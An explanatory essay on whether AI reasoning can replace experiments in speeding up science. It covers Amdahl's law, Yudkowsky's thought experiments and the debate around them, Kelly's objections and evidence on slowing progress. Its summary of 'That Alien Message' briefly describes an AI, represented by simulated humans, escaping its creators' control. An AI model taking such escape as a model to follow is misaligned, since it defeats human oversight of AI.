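# How much scientific and technological progress can be made by thinking alone

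## What thinking, computing, observing and experimenting contribute to research

Scientific research combines desk work, such as reading, deriving, calculating and analysing, with work that needs contact with the physical world, for example at a telescope, a laboratory bench or a patient's bedside. This physical work consists of observing, which means recording what happens by itself, and experimenting, which means arranging conditions and recording the result. The mixture varies a great deal between fields. It matters more now that AI systems reason and write code quickly and at falling cost, while laboratory mice still take as long to grow as before. How far such systems could speed up science depends on how much of science is desk work, and on whether more desk work could replace some of the observing and experimenting.

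### A proof and a drug

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude developed the arguments, which eventually went well beyond what he could follow.

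The proof came as 175,187 files of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every deduction. Rubinstein (2026) ran the files on servers at the University of Waterloo and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all of them compiled, that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels (the small programs that decide whether a step is valid) found no error. Explaining the proof to people is going more slowly. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. All of this work is reasoning or computing, and none of it required measurement.

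The US drug regulator, the FDA, approved daraxonrasib, a pill for pancreatic cancer, in August of the same year, but its history is different. The drug acts on RAS, a family of proteins that switch cell growth on. Mutations keep RAS switched on in more than 90% of tumours of the most common pancreatic type, and for decades chemists had little success in finding molecules that would bind tightly to it. *Concurrent inhibition of oncogenic and wild-type RAS-GTP for cancer therapy* reports that the successful approach began with sanglifehrin A, a natural product that binds tightly to cyclophilin A, a protein abundant in cells. Compounds derived from sanglifehrin A attach to cyclophilin A first, and the pair then forms a surface that binds to active RAS and blocks its signal.

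*Discovery of Daraxonrasib (RMC-6236)* describes the rounds of chemistry it took to turn that idea into a pill. An early compound showed that a reversible inhibitor could interrupt the signal. The chemists then altered the molecule piece by piece and tested the results. A thiazole ring at the centre improved binding to cyclophilin A and potency in cells. A rigid methyl cyclopropyl group made the compound more stable in the body and helped mice absorb it when it was given by mouth. *Translational and Therapeutic Evaluation of RAS-GTP Inhibition by RMC-6236 in RAS-Driven Cancers* covers the laboratory and animal tests that led to the first treatment of patients. The deciding trial enrolled 500 adults, and median survival was 13.2 months on the drug against 6.7 on chemotherapy, according to NDTV's *New Landmark Drug Nearly Doubles Survival In Advanced Pancreatic Cancer, FDA Approves* (2026).

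| Project | Step | New contact with the physical world? |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | Choosing an approach, developing the argument | No |
| Riemann proof | Writing it in Lean and running the checkers | No, but it needs computers |
| Riemann proof | Explaining it to mathematicians | No |
| Daraxonrasib | Learning that sanglifehrin A binds cyclophilin A | Yes, but earlier researchers had done it |
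| Daraxonrasib | Deciding which version of the molecule to make next | No |
| Daraxonrasib | Making each version, testing it in cells and mice | Yes |
| Daraxonrasib | Treating patients and recording how long they live | Yes |
| Daraxonrasib | Analysing the trial and reviewing the application | No |

The trial also had a minimum length that faster statistical analysis could not reduce. To observe a median survival of 13.2 months, doctors must follow at least some patients for longer than that.

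### Cognitive work, existing data and new data

*Cognitive work* is the part of research that consists of reading, reasoning, calculating, coding and analysing, without new contact with the physical world. *Existing data* are measurements already on record, whether or not anyone has analysed them fully. *New data* are measurements that no one has yet made. New data become existing data once someone records them. In 2020 nobody knew how long 500 such patients would live on daraxonrasib or on chemotherapy in this trial. Their survival times are now on record, and a statistician who finds in them next year that some subgroup did unusually well will have made a discovery by cognitive work alone.

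The Riemann proof extended what we know without a new physical measurement. It is a counterexample to the blog post *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, in which chaotropy holds that only such a measurement can extend what we know. The post makes a better point about systems that change, such as an epidemic or the weather. A forecast has to start from the system's current state, but a dataset records a past one, so the dataset begins to go out of date as soon as someone writes it down.

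### Why computing counts as thinking

Computing costs money and electricity, and it can take a long time. The ternary Goldbach conjecture, open since 1742, states that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Vinogradov proved in 1937 that this holds for all odd numbers beyond some very large constant, which left the smaller ones unproved. Harald Helfgott, in *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013), lowered the constant to 10^27 by argument. Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, covered everything below that by computer. Another team had already confirmed that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes, so Helfgott and Platt only needed to find a sequence of primes spaced less than 4 × 10^18 apart. Subtracting a suitable prime in the sequence from any odd number in the range leaves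 an even number that the other team had covered. The full proof therefore depends on large computations as well as on Helfgott's argument.

Computing counts as cognitive work here because a calculation only draws out what its premises and inputs already imply. An engineer who simulates the flow of air over a wing learns what the equations predict. If the equations or starting values describe the air wrongly, the simulation will have the same error, and the engineer will need a wind tunnel test to discover it.

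The other reason is that when the thinker is a machine, thinking is computing. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, computing power equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by the models the company sells to the public. OpenAI had set its agents some 4,000 problems, and the average appears to leave out the computing used on those they failed to solve. It would make little sense to call those hours of reasoning thinking and a Lean checker's hours something else.

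Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, instead lists simulations that occupy whole supercomputers under experiments and data, beside particle accelerators (*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, 2025). That is reasonable for planning a budget, because a queue for a supercomputer delays a project much as a queue for an accelerator does. The five researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought that even if AI companies had 900 times their present cognitive labour, the computing power available for trying out new algorithms would probably limit progress. The gains described in the rest of this section therefore assume that computing is plentiful as well as thinking, and they will be smaller where computing stays scarce.

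### Three questions about "the share of progress"

People who ask how much of scientific progress comes from thinking may have any of these in mind:

- What fraction of a field's present research effort is experiment?
- What fraction of its future discoveries could someone make without new data?
- How much faster would the field go if thinking cost nothing?

The *experimental share* of a field is the fraction of its research that goes into making and measuring things in the physical world. This fraction can be measured by time, cost or number of tasks, which can give different figures. A clinical trial may be one task among hundreds in a drug programme and still take up much of the money and several years.

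The other two answers can't be inferred from the experimental share, as protein structures show. Working out the shape of one protein used to take an entire PhD, as Duraisamy notes, and most of that work was at the bench, so a survey of working time in the field would have shown a high experimental share. Then came AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that can predict a structure from the protein's sequence in seconds. A very large number of the missing structures could then be found without new measurements, though the predictions depended on old ones. Duraisamy guesses that the data behind AlphaFold took 100,000 PhD-years to produce. The gain in speed was also limited to predicting static shapes, and biologists and drug designers need to know much else about a protein.

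Experiment's share of working hours can also understate how much progress depends on it, especially when many people are waiting for one slow step. In a field waiting for a detector that takes ten years to build, theorists might put in 95% of the working hours and experimenters only 5%. But if the open problems all depend on what the detector finds, almost none of the next discoveries can be made without new data, and making the theorists a thousand times faster would not bring those discoveries any sooner.

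How scientists spend their time can reflect habit as well as necessity. The forum post *AI's most important number has never been measured*, which concerns knowledge work in general, points out that the published estimates of how much work must stay human come from studies of how people currently spend their time. None of them measures the minimum that the work requires. Much the same is true of laboratory work, where scientists may run an experiment because it is indispensable or because it takes less effort than a month of hard thought, and a timesheet doesn't record which.

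### Amdahl's law

The usual rule for converting a share of effort into a gain in speed comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), arguing against machines built from many parallel processors, observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on data housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought special-purpose machines might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. With between a fifth and a seventh of the job still running in sequence, extra processors could make the whole job at most five to seven times faster.

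Amdahl wrote no equation, but the one that now carries his name is short. Let a job take one unit of time, and let *p* be the fraction of it that some improvement makes *s* times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the improved part takes *p*/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − *p*). The part that has not been sped up has become a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other steps become.

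For research, *p* is the fraction of a project's time that goes into cognitive work and *s* is how much faster AI makes that work. Duraisamy suggests that *p* is 90% for pure mathematics and 30% for commercial aviation, where engineers must also build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators.

| Thinking becomes faster by | Field with 90% cognitive work | Field with 30% cognitive work |
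|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 1.4 times |
| any amount | at most 10 times | at most 1.4 times |

Duraisamy offers both percentages as rough guesses, so measured shares are a better starting point where they exist. Errors in *p* matter most when *p* is close to 100%. If the true figure for the first field were 95%, its ceiling would be 20 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. Raising the second field's figure from 30% to 35% lifts its ceiling only from 1.4 to 1.5 times.

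The time outside *p* also includes delays that involve neither thinking nor measuring. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, visas, and peer review that can take years. A field that spends little of its time on experiments could still be slow because of such delays. The value of *s* will also vary across kinds of cognitive work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not carry far beyond mathematics and code, in which case a biologist's reasoning would speed up much less than a number theorist's.

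The formula also rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the share of work that can be sped up stays fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged this with results from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where his group ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in these programs had to run in sequence, so by the formula they should have run 110 to 200 times faster. The group reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. They had given the bigger machine bigger problems, with finer grids and more detail, and many processors could share nearly all the added work. Gustafson argued that people with a faster machine rarely keep running the old job. If AI makes reasoning plentiful, scientists might likewise turn to problems that need a lot of it, and Duraisamy warns that the proportions could change once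 AI crosses some threshold. They could also change for the worse if the problems that can be solved by thinking run out first.

The other assumption is that thinking cannot replace experiments, so experiments take as long as before. If better reasoning let scientists in the field with 30% cognitive work predict the outcome of nine experiments in ten and skip them, the experimental part would fall from 70% of the old time to 7%. If thinking also took no time, the field would go about 14 times faster, compared with 1.4 times in the table. For the chemists who developed daraxonrasib, this would have meant knowing that the thiazole ring would work before anyone made the compound. We can't use Amdahl's law to determine whether a better reasoner could have known that from existing data, because the answer depends on the chemistry and the data.

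People disagree about how much AI could speed up science largely because they disagree about these two assumptions. Some think a strong enough reasoner could do without most experiments, because far more can be inferred from existing data than anyone has worked out. Others, including Blekhman, think experiments limit the speed of progress, so the ceiling in the table is roughly right and institutional delays may lower it further. A third group expects the answer to differ by field, as in the economist Benjamin Jones's model, where progress depends on which research tasks AI can take over and how much the remaining tasks slow it down.

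## The view that a strong enough reasoner needs little new data

The best-known case for this view is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than on ours. One night, stars across the sky start to brighten or dim, one every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The changes, read as ones and zeros, form a message of 4,194,304 bits that takes about a month and a half to arrive.

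The scientists notice that the message nearly repeats itself every 32 bits and again every 16,384, which suggests a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. To check their theories, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. Years later, two theories remain. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a stage of a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under fixed local rules. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. Physicists have to revise their equations of motion after the third grid, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

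The senders turn out to be slow, rather unintelligent aliens who are running the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for the people who built it. The humans escape into the outside world within three days of the first conversation by the aliens' clock, or half a billion years by their own.

Yudkowsky concludes that people extract very little of the information in what they observe, and that even Einstein fell "a million light-years" short of the ideal. A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at all cognitive work, and a Bayesian one adjusts its beliefs by the rules of probability. Yudkowsky claims that if a Bayesian superintelligence watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. Two frames give the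 apple's speed, and a third shows the speed changing. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would be directly considering general relativity as a hypothesis, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to using its sensory information efficiently.

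Even in the story, the humans rely a good deal on new data. A planet full of Einsteins studies the first grid for ten years without settling on one theory, then settles on one after about two minutes with the second grid. Later the humans read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, which report the aliens' own experiments, and trick an alien into mixing chemicals for them.

### Counting evidence in bits

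The story relies on measuring evidence in bits. The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability it gives to the observed data. If one theory has twice the likelihood of another, the data favour it by one bit. A ratio of four is two bits, and a ratio of about a million is 20 bits.

Yudkowsky uses a lottery to explain bits of evidence in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*. There are 131,115,985 possible tickets, and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each beep is worth two bits. Ten independent boxes provide 20 bits, but about 125 losing tickets would also pass all ten. A ticket that passes fourteen boxes has odds of about two to one in favor of being the winner.

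Twenty bits are enough for a smaller problem if every bit is perfectly informative. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 equally probable hypotheses is true. Each yes-or-no observation that half the remaining hypotheses predict and the other half rule out eliminates half of them. The first observation leaves 524,288, the second leaves 262,144, and the twentieth leaves one.

No reasoner can do better than this on average. If a share *p* of the hypotheses predicts "yes", then "yes" turns up with probability *p* and removes a share 1 − *p*, while "no" turns up with probability 1 − *p* and removes a share *p*. The average share removed is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than a half. A less efficient reasoner needs more data. One reader of the story considered somebody who eliminates only a quarter of the hypotheses with each bit, and who would need 49 bits where the perfect reasoner needs 20.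 If one bit arrives each day, perfect reasoning would cut this person's wait from 49 days to 20.

Yudkowsky's optimism depends on data arriving much faster than that. One frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. A participant in the later debate guessed that general relativity or quantum theory would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, or about 8,000 bits. By that estimate, one frame contains hundreds of times as many bits as either theory requires. But Yudkowsky gives two reasons why most of those bits may be of little use. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A million pixels of blue sky are highly repetitive, and they may have no measurable connection with the theory.

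In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky applies the same counting to having an idea. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and he argues that this holds for a hunch as well as a formal test. Einstein must therefore have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first wrote them down, and probably enough to be nearly sure of them. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and most are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky answers in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that Einstein succeeded several times in a row, too often for pure luck, and that he did so by studying the character of known laws. Yudkowsky admits that people who guessed right first are more likely to be remembered, and he advises against relying on such reasoning unless experiments are very expensive or dangerous.

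### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky compares Einstein with the ideal of Solomonoff induction, a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that is *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*L*, so each additional bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them. It then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

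A program 120 bits long starts with about a millionth of the weight of one 100 bits long. To catch up, it must gain 20 bits of evidence from observations that it predicts better than the shorter one does. If both predict every observation equally well, its relative weight stays at about a millionth, however many observations there are.

Nobody can run the full method, because some programs run forever without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them, so a machine checking the list could not always tell whether a program that had produced nothing yet would eventually produce the right output. A real reasoner could limit the length and running time of the programs it tried, but there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and it would need shortcuts to find the few worth trying. Nobody knows how close a physical machine could come to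 the ideal.

Solomonoff induction also makes one reading of the webcam claim trivial, because it considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives. The claim is interesting only if general relativity would rank high enough for a reasoner with limited time to consider it.

### Six substitutes for an experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more practical version of the argument in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they begin by accepting that even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts when two-thirds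 of a job is sped up tenfold.

But they hold that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results", and they list six ways to reduce that need by thinking. The last column gives a condition that each method depends on, which is not part of their list.

| Method | Does it need new data? | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | No | The observations contain the answer |
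| Find a faster test that is about as reliable | Yes | The fast test tracks the slow one |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | Yes | Their errors differ and so average out |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | Yes | The effects can be told apart |
| Build devices that run experiments faster | Yes | The process itself can go faster |
| Build something that works under each of the ten best guesses | No | The truth is among the guesses |

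Four of the six still require measurements, but fewer or quicker ones. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a field with 30% cognitive work, better reasoning made half the experiments unnecessary and halved the length of the rest. The experimental part would shrink from 70% of the original time to 17.5%, and the ceiling on the speedup would rise from 1.4 times to 5.7. These proportions are invented, and the supplement gives no estimate of the real ones.

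Its main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million below its $3 billion budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved. Clever people can speed up a slow measurement, as they did here, but they still had to read the genome because nobody could have deduced it. For the first method, Yudkowsky and Soares point to robots that learn to move in simulation, sometimes without any practice in the real world. These robots can skip the practice because other people have already measured the physics used in the simulator.

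The GPS satellites are a precedent for the sixth method. According to the supplement, engineers programmed them with two clocks, one that accounted for relativity and one that did not. Providing for every possibility works well when there are only a few and it takes few resources, but a doctor with ten theories about a patient's illness usually can't give ten treatments at once.

Space probes are perhaps the best evidence that people think more before a test when the test is expensive. Software engineers release imperfect programs and repair them, because each trial costs little. The designers of a probe spend years checking it before launch, and they fit it with general-purpose instruments that they can direct from Earth if they think of a new experiment later. If AI made thinking cheap, every laboratory might find it worthwhile to plan this carefully.

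### The apple and the blade of grass

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The analysis interprets the claim more strongly than it is worded. On this reading, three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the AI's list of hypotheses, and an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. The analysis assumes the AI has no other information but can decode the images and do any mathematics.

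The first few frames do contain a lot of information. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre shift further than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. An AI could infer from this that it is looking at a solid, three-dimensional object. The third frame reveals acceleration. After that, each new frame quickly adds less, and the twenty-first shows little that the first twenty did not. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more than a low-resolution one.

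Newton's law covers not only the downward acceleration of apples but the attraction between all masses, which weakens as the square of the distance. Two falling apples attract each other so weakly that a video shows them falling side by side without visibly moving together, which seems to count against the law. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple about one nanometre. (The figure in titotal's post is about a tenth of this, because the calculation doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) If the webcam's picture is a metre wide, one nanometre is less than a millionth of a pixel.

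A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the gravity of another apple beside it. Averaging over many videos might not remove the breeze's effect, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which could draw them together as gravity does. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in 1798, he used a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts, an experiment that, as titotal remarks, nobody does by accident.

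To explain the fall by mutual attraction, the AI would have to suppose that an object some 10^25 times as massive as an apple lies out of view. It could explain the fall more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. The AI also could not infer that the force weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity increases by only about three parts in ten million during a fall of one metre, which no webcam could detect.

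General relativity is much harder still to detect. The corrections that depend on an apple's speed are of the order of (*v*/*c*)², where *v* is its speed and *c* the speed of light. An apple reaches three metres per second after falling about half a metre. At that speed the correction is one part in 10^16, or 5 × 10^−17 metres over the whole fall, which is a few hundredths of the width of a proton. Averaging *N* measurements divides random error by the square root of *N*. If each frame locates the apple to within a millimetre, with purely random errors, it would take about 4 × 10^26 measurements to see the correction. At 30 frames a second, that is about 400 million billion years of video.

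Newton's theory and Einstein's therefore predict the same pixels. In Solomonoff's scheme, their relative weights don't change, and the theory with the shorter program keeps the higher weight. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write than Einstein's, and the rule that objects near the ground accelerate at a constant rate is shorter than either. According to titotal, the grass adds little information because its shape depends on its density and internal structure, which the camera can't measure.

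### Replies to the apple argument

Several readers doubted that Newton's theory is simpler. Solomonoff induction penalises a law only for its length, not for how slow it is to compute. Einstein's equations take one line once the mathematics of curved space is available, and a mind fluent in that mathematics might find them as natural as Newton's. The reply was that this may be true for someone who knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, as Einstein did, but that three pictures of an apple don't provide that knowledge.

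Other readers looked for information in the light instead of the motion. From shadows, reflections and the slight colour fringes produced by the lens, the AI might work out how light behaves, then electromagnetism, and then relativity. But an ordinary camera reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, using filters whose properties the AI does not know. Spectral lines, which reveal how atoms behave, would be almost impossible to recover from those numbers.

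Another argument starts from the fact that apples exist. Stable matter and living things seem to need quantum mechanics, so a reasoner that worked out which simple laws allow apples and people to exist might arrive at modern physics without measuring any motion. titotal's post deliberately used pictures that would mislead such a reasoner. Both were computer graphics, and the software that produced them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Defenders answered, correctly, that somebody in a world with real physics had made the software, but the AI would then have to reason about the programmers too.

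The whole program-length approach has another problem. Besides the laws of physics, a program that predicts pixels has to describe a planet, an apple, a camera and how the camera turns light into numbers. This description is probably far longer than the laws, so an ideal reasoner might prefer worse laws if they made the rest of the program shorter.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders gave up the claim about three frames and kept the broader point that people extract only a small part of the information in their data. titotal agrees that no real AI would be as restricted as the one in the thought experiment. A real system would start with all of recorded science, including the results of every published experiment on gravity.

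Background knowledge like this can make a small observation very informative. Mark Xu gives an example. Before a stranger speaks, the odds that his name is Mark Xu are perhaps one in a million. After he says that it is, they are at least 20 to 1, a gain of about 24 bits from two words. The words are so informative only because the listener already knows that people rarely lie about their names.

*Superintelligence and physical law* (2016) describes a program that took only a few hours to find the Hamiltonian of a double pendulum, the expression for its energy from which its motion can be derived. The program tried huge numbers of formulas, working from recordings of the pendulum's movement. But its search had part of Newtonian mechanics built in, and it could not have found Newton's laws from three video frames of a falling apple.

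Giving an AI the scientific record helps most with questions that can be answered from it. Researchers have already settled many of these, so for a large share of the questions still open, the evidence in the record is missing or ambiguous. Some others remain open because nobody has thought about them hard enough. An AI that has read Cavendish's result can calculate how strongly two apples attract each other without watching any apples. For a quantity that nobody has measured and that known results do not determine, it would be in much the same position as the AI with the webcam.

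## The view that experiment sets the pace

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave that mocking name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He had in mind a forecast in which the first AI smarter than people takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later, a courier delivers a set that assembles itself into a device for building more advanced devices. Kelly supposes that such an AI appears on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the next day.

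According to Kelly, no amount of reading and reflection will reveal how cells age, because nobody has collected enough of the right data. An AI could not study every past experiment on nuclear fission and design a working fusion reactor in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks, since nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism.

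Kelly (2017) repeats most of this in a longer essay and adds that experiments often produce contradictory data, which take further experiments to sort out. In another post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he remarks that people who keep doing an experiment until it works sometimes beat cleverer rivals. In *three modes of cognition*, Kelly (2026) grants that AI already has far more book knowledge than we do, but he still finds that it lacks a reliable sense of how physical things behave and doesn't learn from its mistakes as a worker does on the job.

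### Facts that follow from no law

Kelly gives examples rather than a general argument, and the problems he chooses are hard for different reasons. Physicists need a collider because they don't know which laws hold at energies nobody has reached. They know the laws that govern a fusion reactor, but the behaviour of its hot gas is very hard to calculate. Fission splits heavy nuclei and fusion joins light ones, so asking what an AI could design from decades of fusion experiments would be a fairer test than asking what it could design from fission experiments. Ageing is hard partly because so much of biology is the result of historical accidents.

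The drug daraxonrasib depends on the facts that human cells contain a lot of cyclophilin A and that a bacterium makes a molecule that sticks to it. Both facts resulted from billions of years of mutation and selection, which could have gone differently under the same laws of physics, so someone who knew every law of nature and nothing else could not have deduced either one. Nor could they have deduced a drug's side effects. A pill aimed at one protein meets thousands of others in the body, and whether it also sticks to one in the heart depends on the shape that evolution happened to give that protein.

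A physicist can hope to guess a law because laws are short, but a genome is too long to guess and has to be looked up. The estimate for general relativity in the previous section was about 8,000 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so writing it out in full takes about 6.2 billion bits.

Facts of this kind carry information about one another because they share a history. Mice and people inherited most of their genes from a common ancestor, so a biologist who has read the mouse genome can predict much of the human one. AlphaFold's predictions likewise depend on protein structures that biologists had already measured. The argument therefore shows that people must observe many such facts, but not that they must observe every one. It also gives no way to tell how many a good reasoner could infer from the others.

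Kelly also says that thinking could never discover how telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, fall off. But in 1971 the Soviet biologist Alexei Olovnikov reasoned from existing data that the enzymes that copy DNA cannot copy the end of a strand, so chromosomes must get slightly shorter each time a cell divides. This would explain why human cells in a dish eventually stop dividing, which other biologists had reported ten years earlier. He was right about the shortening, but biologists did not measure it in ageing human cells until 1990, and it is still unclear how much it contributes to the ageing of a whole person.

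### Experiments that wait for one another

Suppose a project needs ten six-month experiments in a row, and each has two possible results that determine what to try next. Even if thinking takes no time, the project takes five years. Extra laboratories don't help unless they start the second experiment before anyone knows the result of the first.

They can do that by preparing for both results. If they run the first experiment together with both versions of the second, one of the three will be useless, but they will complete two steps in six months. The project then takes two and a half years and 15 experiments. Running every possible experiment at once would take only six months but require 1,023 experiments, or about 2.4 million if each had five possible results. A good reasoner could skip many of these experiments by predicting which results are likely.

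This works only if the second experiment doesn't need something that the first one produces. Researchers can't test a drug on a strain of mice that doesn't exist yet. Blekhman notes that breeding mice to the right genotype takes many months, and that for some diseases the mice must then age before researchers can get a useful reading.

He also gives an example in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time. Doing both 100 times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5%. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out data analysis, coding and writing, which AI also speeds up. Several of the slowest steps on his list involve no experiment, such as a successful grant application, which takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award.

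### Limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think such limits will slow AI's effects everywhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They distinguish between AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications. They expect each to move at its own speed. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and should lie there, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

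The argument from slow adoption is mainly about how soon people will use discoveries. Even if regulators take three years to approve a drug, chemists have already discovered it. Slow adoption holds back science itself only where use produces data, as when doctors learn of a rare side effect after many patients have taken a drug.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* (2025) deals with discovery more directly. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they collect, progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. Their evidence comes from Park and colleagues, Milojevic, Collison and Nielsen, Clancy, and Bloom and colleagues.

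| Study | What it measures | Finding | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Whether later papers cite a paper without also citing its sources, a sign that it was "disruptive" | Disruptive papers are a shrinking share of the total, and their number is roughly constant | Citation habits change, and AlphaFold does not count as disruptive |
| Milojevic | Number of different phrases in the titles of papers | It rose until the early 2000s, then stagnated | A new idea can go by an old name |
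| Collison and Nielsen | Scientists' comparisons of Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s | Later discoveries seem about as important as earlier ones | The comparison ends in the 1980s |
| Clancy | Share of Nobel-winning papers from the 20 years before the prize | It fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015 | Recognition may take longer than it used to |
| Bloom and colleagues | Growth in the economy, computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy, relative to the number of researchers | Growth is steady or falling while researchers multiply | These depend on much besides research |

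The Nobel dates could even be a sign that deserving discoveries have become more common. Each prize goes to at most three people a year, so more such discoveries would mean a longer queue and older winning papers. The figures for computer chips depend on the choice of scale. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years counts as steady growth, although each doubling adds about as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every measure has flaws. They consider it very clear that progress has fallen relative to the people and money that go into science, but less clear whether it has slowed overall.

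The paradox only partly supports Kelly. Many of the additional papers report experiments, so scientists have done far more measuring as well as far more thinking, without a proportionate increase in progress. This could be because the important experiments must be done in sequence, but it could also be because the easy discoveries are gone. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the second explanation is enough, because new fields with easy problems keep appearing. They put more weight on scientists' limited attention. When there are too many papers to read, scientists fall back on the ones that are already famous.

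If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI that helps everyone write more papers could make matters worse. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science* in which researchers who started using language models posted one-third to one-half more papers, though the count doesn't measure their quality. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about answers that nobody understands. Their example is William Thurston, a mathematician who proved so many of the main theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that other mathematicians left the field. He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow, and others could no longer get credit for proving the most prominent results.

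One reader objected that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while the people who promise a century of progress in a decade have very different future systems in mind. An AI that could read every paper carefully would not be limited by attention as we are. It might also build on a proof that no mathematician fully understood. People would still need to understand enough of its work to decide what to trust and what to use.

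### Faster experiments

In 2017 Kelly expected AI to accelerate scientific discovery significantly, and he objects only to the idea of instant progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This roughly tenfold speed-up is consistent with Kelly's argument. By Amdahl's law, though, it would require the total time spent on experiments and delays to shrink to less than a tenth of the time that research takes now.

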